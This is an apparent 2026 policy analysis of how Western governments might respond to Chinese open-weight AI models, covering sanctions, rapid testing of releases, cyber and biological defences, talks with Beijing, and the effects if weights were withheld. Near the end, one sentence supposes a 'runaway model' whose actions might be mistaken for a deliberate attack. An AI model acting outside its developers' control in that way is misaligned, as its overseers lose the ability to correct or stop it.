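*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. It says this would effectively block American access to their technology, but Z.ai's case suggests it would not. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 and has kept publishing its flagship models. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from an American website.

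The Treasury sanctions that Bessent threatened in July over the distillation dispute would be stronger. Moonshot could lose investors and suppliers as well as its American royalties, which might delay its next model. Officials had not imposed the sanctions as of the Hindustan Times report.

Sanctions could also make a developer more or less likely to publish its next model, and it is hard to say which. An open release would earn less if sanctions cut off royalties. But a sanctioned company could hardly sell a closed model to Americans either, so publishing might be the only way to reach them.

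Bessent's critics say sanctions would mostly hurt American companies. Nearly 200 start-ups warned the White House that losing access to Chinese open models would cripple hundreds of American AI businesses, according to China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised to take "all measures necessary" if Chinese interests are seriously harmed. Supporters of sanctions can reply that developers will keep copying American models if they face no penalty. That is a reason to penalise proven copying, but technical barriers may work better. Anthropic says its new barriers have reduced the amount of reasoning text that copiers can extract by 90% to 99%, Zhou reports.

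### Testing each release

Governments don't need new powers to test an open model, because they can download it, but testing it quickly enough is harder. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Chinese developers have recently waited only nine to 14 days between putting a flagship model on sale and publishing its weights, so an assessment that long would come too late to warn anyone before the weights are public.

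CAISI and AISI were faster with Kimi K3. They ran only a few hacking tests on the hosted model, so they could publish the results before the weights came out. A similar approach could work for other releases, with a short test of hacking and biological abilities in the first week and a full assessment of the downloaded weights later.

Quick tests are useful even though they can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model, and even though DeepSeek often releases the weights at launch. If tests show that a new model can build working exploits for web browsers, browser makers can hurry out fixes and companies can install them sooner. Agencies can also learn which models are secure enough to use. Some readers will suspect CAISI of favouring American models, so it is worth continuing to test jointly with AISI and to use public benchmarks that others can repeat.

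### Stronger defences

Better defences are the only measure here that directly reduces the harm from copies already in circulation. They also work against attackers who use American models or no AI at all. The House report recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Existing agencies could do most of this if they had more funding.

The most useful step against cyberattacks is to find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and open models can help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. A ban on Chinese models in critical infrastructure should therefore make an exception for security work, as the FIREWALL Act does for security research.

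Companies that use the models can limit the damage from a bad one by taking precautions that make sense for any model. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks that nobody has altered the model files and accepts only secure file formats.

To guard against biological weapons, governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Someone who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. Governments can also pay for earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production.

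The main objection to relying on defence is that it is slow and never complete. A hospital with two IT staff may take months to install a fix that a bank installs in a day. This is a reason to help small organisations first, perhaps by paying for shared security services. Bans are not a substitute, because they wouldn't protect the hospital from an attacker who ignored them.

### Talks with Beijing

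Only the Chinese government can reliably delay the release of a Chinese model's weights, and its draft licensing rules would give it an opportunity to do so. The United States could ask Beijing to have developers test their largest models for hacking and biological abilities before uploading them, in return for American companies doing the same.

China's Commerce Ministry called for more dialogue on AI in July, in the same statement that rejected the distillation accusations. China has its own networks to protect, so it may agree to help with AI safety. But the Trump administration has been drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI frameworks, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Pressing allies to reject Chinese AI would make it harder to get China's help with safety.

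Critics of such talks could argue that China might hide bad results or use the tests to learn how Americans measure hacking ability. Open weights reduce the first risk because American testers can repeat the tests once a model is public, and a false result would damage China's credibility in the next round. To avoid revealing methods, each country could run its own tests and exchange only scores on public benchmarks. An agreement would be harder to check for models whose weights were never published.

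### Europe, Britain and Japan

The European Union's main instrument is its AI Act, which applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. By the estimates given earlier, Kimi K3 is probably over the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training falls just short of it, but later training may have pushed the total above it. The EU can eventually order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, though that wouldn't delete copies already downloaded.

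Britain's most visible contribution has been testing. AISI has published its own estimates of the lag and worked with CAISI on Kimi K3. Neither effort required Britain to decide whether companies should use Chinese models.

A ban would be awkward for Japan because its government has helped fund models built on Chinese ones. Besides Rakuten's, these include a model from the laboratory Abeja that uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire. South Korea took a narrower approach in February 2025, when its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek's service on their computers, mainly to protect data.

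### How much time restrictions on Western models buy

If the US government forbids an American company to release a model that is good at hacking, but an equally good Chinese model is already free to download, attackers can use the Chinese one. The rule then prevents little misuse, and American customers can't use the American model. If the American model is ahead, the rule keeps its extra abilities from most attackers until an open model catches up. The time by which open models lag behind the American model is therefore a rough measure of how long the rule delays misuse.

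| Open model | Ability tested | Closed model used for comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attacks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 8 months | Help Net Security |

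The lags run from the closed model's launch to the publication of the open weights. The last row is the least exact, because Irregular said only that GLM-5.3 had followed a progression it first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2. The figures suggest that restricting the best American model would keep most attackers from getting its hacking ability for four to eight months. Restricting a model three months behind the best American one would delay them by only one to five months.

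The value of that time depends on what defenders do with it. If a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months, about 840 would still be open after Z.ai's two-week delay, 250 after four months, and about 60 after eight months. These figures are invented, but they show why a restriction should come with early access for defenders. Interconnects notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Defenders who got access as soon as an American model was finished could therefore have a longer head start than the table shows.

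For hacking, a sensible rule would be to restrict a new Western model only if it added something dangerous to what the best downloadable model can already do. The threshold would rise as Chinese developers published better models. The serious drawback is that Moonshot already follows a similar rule, so if American companies did too, developers in each country could justify a new release by pointing to the other country's last one. For biological weapons, governments should instead set a fixed limit, because the first developer to publish a model that gives serious help with making them would do harm that defenders can't quickly repair.

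American companies may object that any mandatory test would help China catch up. A two-week test would use up only a small part of a four-month lead, and companies could keep working on their next model during it. The objection is stronger against a restriction lasting many months, because the company would lose sales, possibly to a Chinese rival. Letting vetted customers use the model during that time would recover some of those sales and give defenders the access they need.

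### Measures useful in either scenario

Better defences, quick testing and early access for defenders are worth funding whether or not Chinese developers keep releasing the weights of their flagship models. Even if they all stopped, attackers would still have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and could train them further. Testers could still examine closed Chinese models through paid access, though less thoroughly. Companies would still need to know which models their products contain, because the old weights would stay in use.

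Narrow limits on Chinese models in government and the most sensitive infrastructure are also reasonable in both cases, especially limits on services that send data to China. Talks about testing before release would be worth attempting even if the models were closed, since closed models can help attackers too. The case for sanctions and a general ban on open weights is much weaker, because they would hurt American companies immediately and would not remove the copies attackers already have.

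## Western policy if Chinese flagships are delayed or withheld

If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their flagship models, companies that run Chinese models on their own machines could keep using the ones they have. They would be affected later, when they needed a better model and couldn't download one. How soon that happened would depend on how they use the weights, and on whether the developers published their flagships late, published only lesser models, or published nothing.

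### Three products built on Chinese weights

Cursor, the American coding company, made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names three models that the company considered as a starting point, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. On Cursor's own test of programming knowledge, Kimi scored 83% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 93%, but Cursor could not download GPT-5.4's weights. Thorbecke cites an investor who estimates that, of the companies that pitch to his firm and use open models, about 80% use Chinese ones.

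A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its Kimi base, K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. He had a reason to play down Kimi's part. But if he was right, and K2.5 took at least as much computing as the earlier Kimi K2, Cursor used at least 9×10^24 FLOP of its own, enough to pre-train Kimi K2 three times. Cursor therefore probably had access to enough computing to train its own base model, and Kimi mainly reduced the time, data and experience it needed.

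Rakuten built its AI 3.0 model on DeepSeek V3. Part of the funding came from GENIAC, a programme that Japan's economy ministry says should secure the country's capacity to develop generative AI. Rakuten's launch announcement (2026) credited "the open source community" but did not mention DeepSeek. A government preparing for Chinese developers to withhold weights would first have to find out which of the models it funds are built on Chinese ones.

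Singapore's national AI programme switched the base of Sea-Lion, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, from Meta's models to Alibaba's in 2025, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba trained the new base model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens, and the programme then trained it on another 100 billion tokens of regional text, about 0.3% as much. The switch shows that a national programme can change suppliers if another supplier offers a good enough model.

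### Who would notice, and when

If weights came out months late, Cursor would be among the first affected. It launched Composer 2 within about two months of K2.5's release, so with a six-month wait it would have had to start from an older model. Hosts would also lose the months when demand for a new model is highest. A delay would hardly affect Rakuten. It launched its model in March 2026, and the DeepSeek V3 base may have been more than a year old, since the first version of V3 came out in December 2024. Sea-Lion does not compete at the frontier either, as the Singaporean minister Tan (2025) pointed out in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

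If developers published only smaller models, Cursor and Rakuten would be affected at their next upgrade, since K2.5 has about a trillion weights and Rakuten's model about 700 billion. AI Singapore could still get a base model for Sea-Lion, whose May 2026 version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, has 27 billion weights and fits on one Nvidia H100. But it could lose access to the kind of larger model it used to train that version. It trained Sea-Lion to imitate an open Qwen model with 397 billion weights by matching the probabilities that the larger model gives to each possible next token, and an API rarely shows all of these. Weakened flagships would matter less to all three, unless the developers cut much more than Moonshot cut from K3.1 Pro. Security teams that use open models to find flaws would lose the most from weakened flagships.

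If no new weights came out at all, small projects would suffer as well. AI Singapore moved to a newer Qwen base about six months after adopting its previous base, so it would probably feel the lack of a new one within a year. Universities and companies in poorer countries would be worst off, because they can't train a replacement and may not be able to pay for a closed service. A complete halt would require more than a few firms to change their minds, since any firm still releasing weights could fill the gap.

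### Why old copies keep working and lose value

Model files don't expire, and a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Transpacifica notes that Chinese firms might remove old weights from their main release sites to comply with a new rule, but that this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

The copies would fall behind instead. The best open models were six or seven months behind the frontier in autumn 2026. If nobody anywhere published a better one for a year, and the frontier kept moving, they would be 18 or 19 months behind. Their training data would also become more outdated. A coding model trained in 2026 has not been trained on software libraries written in 2027. It can look them up, but this takes time and tokens.

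Further training slows the decline. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training the same Moonshot Kimi checkpoint it had used for Composer 2, according to Pulse 2.0's *Composer 2.5 Upgrade Improves AI Coding Performance And Long-Running Task Execution*. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, with ten times as much computing power. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggests that Cursor may soon stop relying on Moonshot. But Cursor said that a lack of computing power had held it back until it partnered with SpaceX, and few users of Chinese models could find a partner with a data centre the size of Colossus 2.

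### Funding or buying replacements

The most direct response to Chinese developers withholding weights is to fund other open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) notes that the American and Chinese action plans both call for open models, so there is political support for this. Nvidia set up the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam, Thinking Machines and others pool data, research and computing to build open models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Nvidia profits when more people run their own models, so it has a reason to keep funding this work.

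The argument against this is the cost of catching up. Singapore's programme for national language models has a budget of S$70 million, or roughly US$55 million, while Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 alone. A small country can adapt a base model with that budget but can't build a replacement for a Chinese flagship. Several governments could pool their funds, or they could take the cheaper option of further training the last published Kimi or GLM model. However, proposed American bans on models derived from Chinese ones could exclude the resulting model from some government work.

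Japan is also buying from its own companies. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial of models from five Japanese companies in the government's AI service. SoftBank (2026) planned to offer its group's Sarashina model to companies and local governments from June. These purchases keep data in Japan and give local developers steady income, though the models may be weaker than the ones they replace. Some foreign dependence also remains, since SoftBank's service runs on a cloud platform from Oracle, an American company.

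### American closed services

A company that lost access to new Chinese weights could rent a stronger American model without training or hosting anything, but many customers don't need the strongest model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at about 90% of American capability for a lower price, and Anthropic's Fable cost five times as much per output token in the summer as Kimi K3.1 Pro does now.

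Customers outside the United States also risk losing access. In June, the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions covered only some of Anthropic's most powerful models, according to the Associated Press, but a Japanese or German company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have had no copy of the model to fall back on. This risk is much smaller for American companies.

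### Services hosted in China

Chinese developers could keep selling access to flagships whose weights they withhold, and China's draft export rules do not restrict such services. This would probably be the cheapest way to use a recent Chinese model. But the customer's data would go to a Chinese company, and the developer could change or withdraw the model at any time.

Beijing could also restrict the service later. The Commerce Ministry's reported talks with developers in July covered limits on closed models as well as open ones, according to Transpacifica. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export catalogue as a list of "weaponizable dependencies", technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

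These risks matter more for some uses than for others. A company that translates published documents reveals nothing secret and can switch services in a day or two. A hospital that sends patient records, or a firm whose product works with only one model, should not accept these risks.

### Licensed weights and the foreign host

A buyer could also pay a Chinese developer for a private copy of a withheld flagship. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 is a similar case. When it became public, Moonshot said that Cursor had gone through the American host Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. But anyone could download K2.5, so Moonshot did not have to trust Fireworks to keep the weights secret.

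A private copy of the weights would keep the buyer's data out of China and continue to work after a dispute. The developer would worry about leaks, so it would probably sell copies only to large companies, which would leave out independent researchers. It might also forbid buyers to alter the model.

China's draft rules would make such a deal slower than an open release. The rules apply to the Chinese exporter, but the foreign host would bear much of the delay. Moonshot would apparently need an ordinary licence, not an automatic one, to put a restricted, unpublished model on Amazon's servers, so Amazon might have to wait about six weeks. The draft also restricts methods for running large models faster, so Moonshot's engineers might need permission to help Amazon serve the model efficiently, possibly for each new version.

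Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks such requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies. A careful host would ask for a contract that lets it keep running its current version if Beijing refuses to license the next one. The host could avoid needing a licence by passing its customers' requests to Moonshot's own service, but then it would have no model to run if that service stopped.

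### What closure would do for security

If Chinese developers stopped releasing their flagships' weights, dangerous abilities would spread more slowly, though not at once, because attackers would still have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The benefit would grow as closed models improved. Open models are now four to eight months behind on hacking, and after a year they would be 16 to 20 months behind if nobody improved them or published better ones. Attackers could still rent a Chinese flagship, but its developer could notice them and cut them off if it wanted to. The benefit would be greatest for biological weapons, because defences against them take so long to build.

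Western governments could undo this benefit by paying for an open model as dangerous as the unreleased Chinese flagship, because attackers could use that model instead. A replacement no better at hacking than the older Chinese models could still help Rakuten or AI Singapore if it had newer knowledge or was cheaper to run.

Western governments would also know less about Chinese progress. They could still test the models Chinese companies sold, but only with the companies' filters in place, and they could not test models kept for internal research. If one of those internal models helped its developer overtake American developers, officials who still believed China was six months behind might learn of the lead only from its effects.

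Without weights to check, officials might also believe exaggerated reports of a secret Chinese lead, and American companies might cite those reports as a reason to shorten their own safety tests. A hidden lead is unlikely at present, because Chinese developers have far less computing power and their best public models score well below the American ones. Losing the ability to check their progress would matter more if the gap narrowed.

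Governments could look for other sources of information:

| Substitute | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | A particular model's dangerous abilities, possibly with its filters off | Covers only the models that China agrees to submit |
| Incident channel | That something has gone wrong, and whether it was an accident | Comes after the event and relies on honest reports |
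| Intelligence | Hidden models, chip use and plans | Often uncertain, and outsiders can't check it |

Joint testing is the closest substitute for access to the weights. A developer could submit a weaker model than its best, but testers could at least compare it with the version on sale. China and the United States are further along on a channel for AI incidents that could threaten national security, on which the Associated Press reported progress in October. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model's actions for a deliberate attack, but it would reveal little about how capable Chinese models were.

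Intelligence gathering would be the only way to find a model that China did not want to reveal, so it would matter most if Chinese developers closed off their models completely. A tip about a hidden model would also give American officials something specific to ask about in talks.

### Whether closure would be good for the West

If Chinese developers withheld their flagship weights, American developers would face less cheap competition, and victims of cyberattacks would face attackers with older tools. The change would hurt the start-ups, universities and allied governments that build on Chinese weights, as well as the testers who study them.

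The commercial benefit is a poor reason to call closure good for the West as a whole. Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's gains would come from American and allied customers paying higher prices, and some customers would drop projects they could no longer afford. Supporters could reply that the extra revenue would pay for frontier research.

Governments worried about depending on Chinese weights have more to gain from building alternatives while the weights are still available than from closure. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free Chinese weights to Huawei's telecoms equipment, and argues that China gives them away to sell the technology around them and "own the dependency". These governments could welcome closure as an end to that dependence, but a sudden closure would cause the loss of supply that makes dependence dangerous.

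Some would also count harm to China's chip industry as a gain. Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model once its weights are public. But a developer could give Huawei the weights privately, so the harm from not publishing them would probably be small.

The security benefit is a much better argument for closure, especially where organisations are slow to fix flaws or where the risk is biological weapons. Closure would hurt users, but some more than others. A company like Cursor could train its own model or pay someone else for one, whereas a university in a poor country might have to keep using old weights. Hidden progress would do little harm while China was well behind but could become a serious problem if it caught up.

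A delay of several months would probably suit Western interests better than either immediate release or complete closure. If Chinese developers waited six months before publishing, their weights would be about a year behind the frontier, so defenders would have had that long to prepare with comparable American models. Testers could still examine the weights eventually, and Sea-Lion and Rakuten would lose little. Cursor and the hosts would lose the most, but they can afford alternatives more easily than most. Six months would not be long enough for the most dangerous biological abilities, and Western governments should prefer that developers never publish weights that have them.
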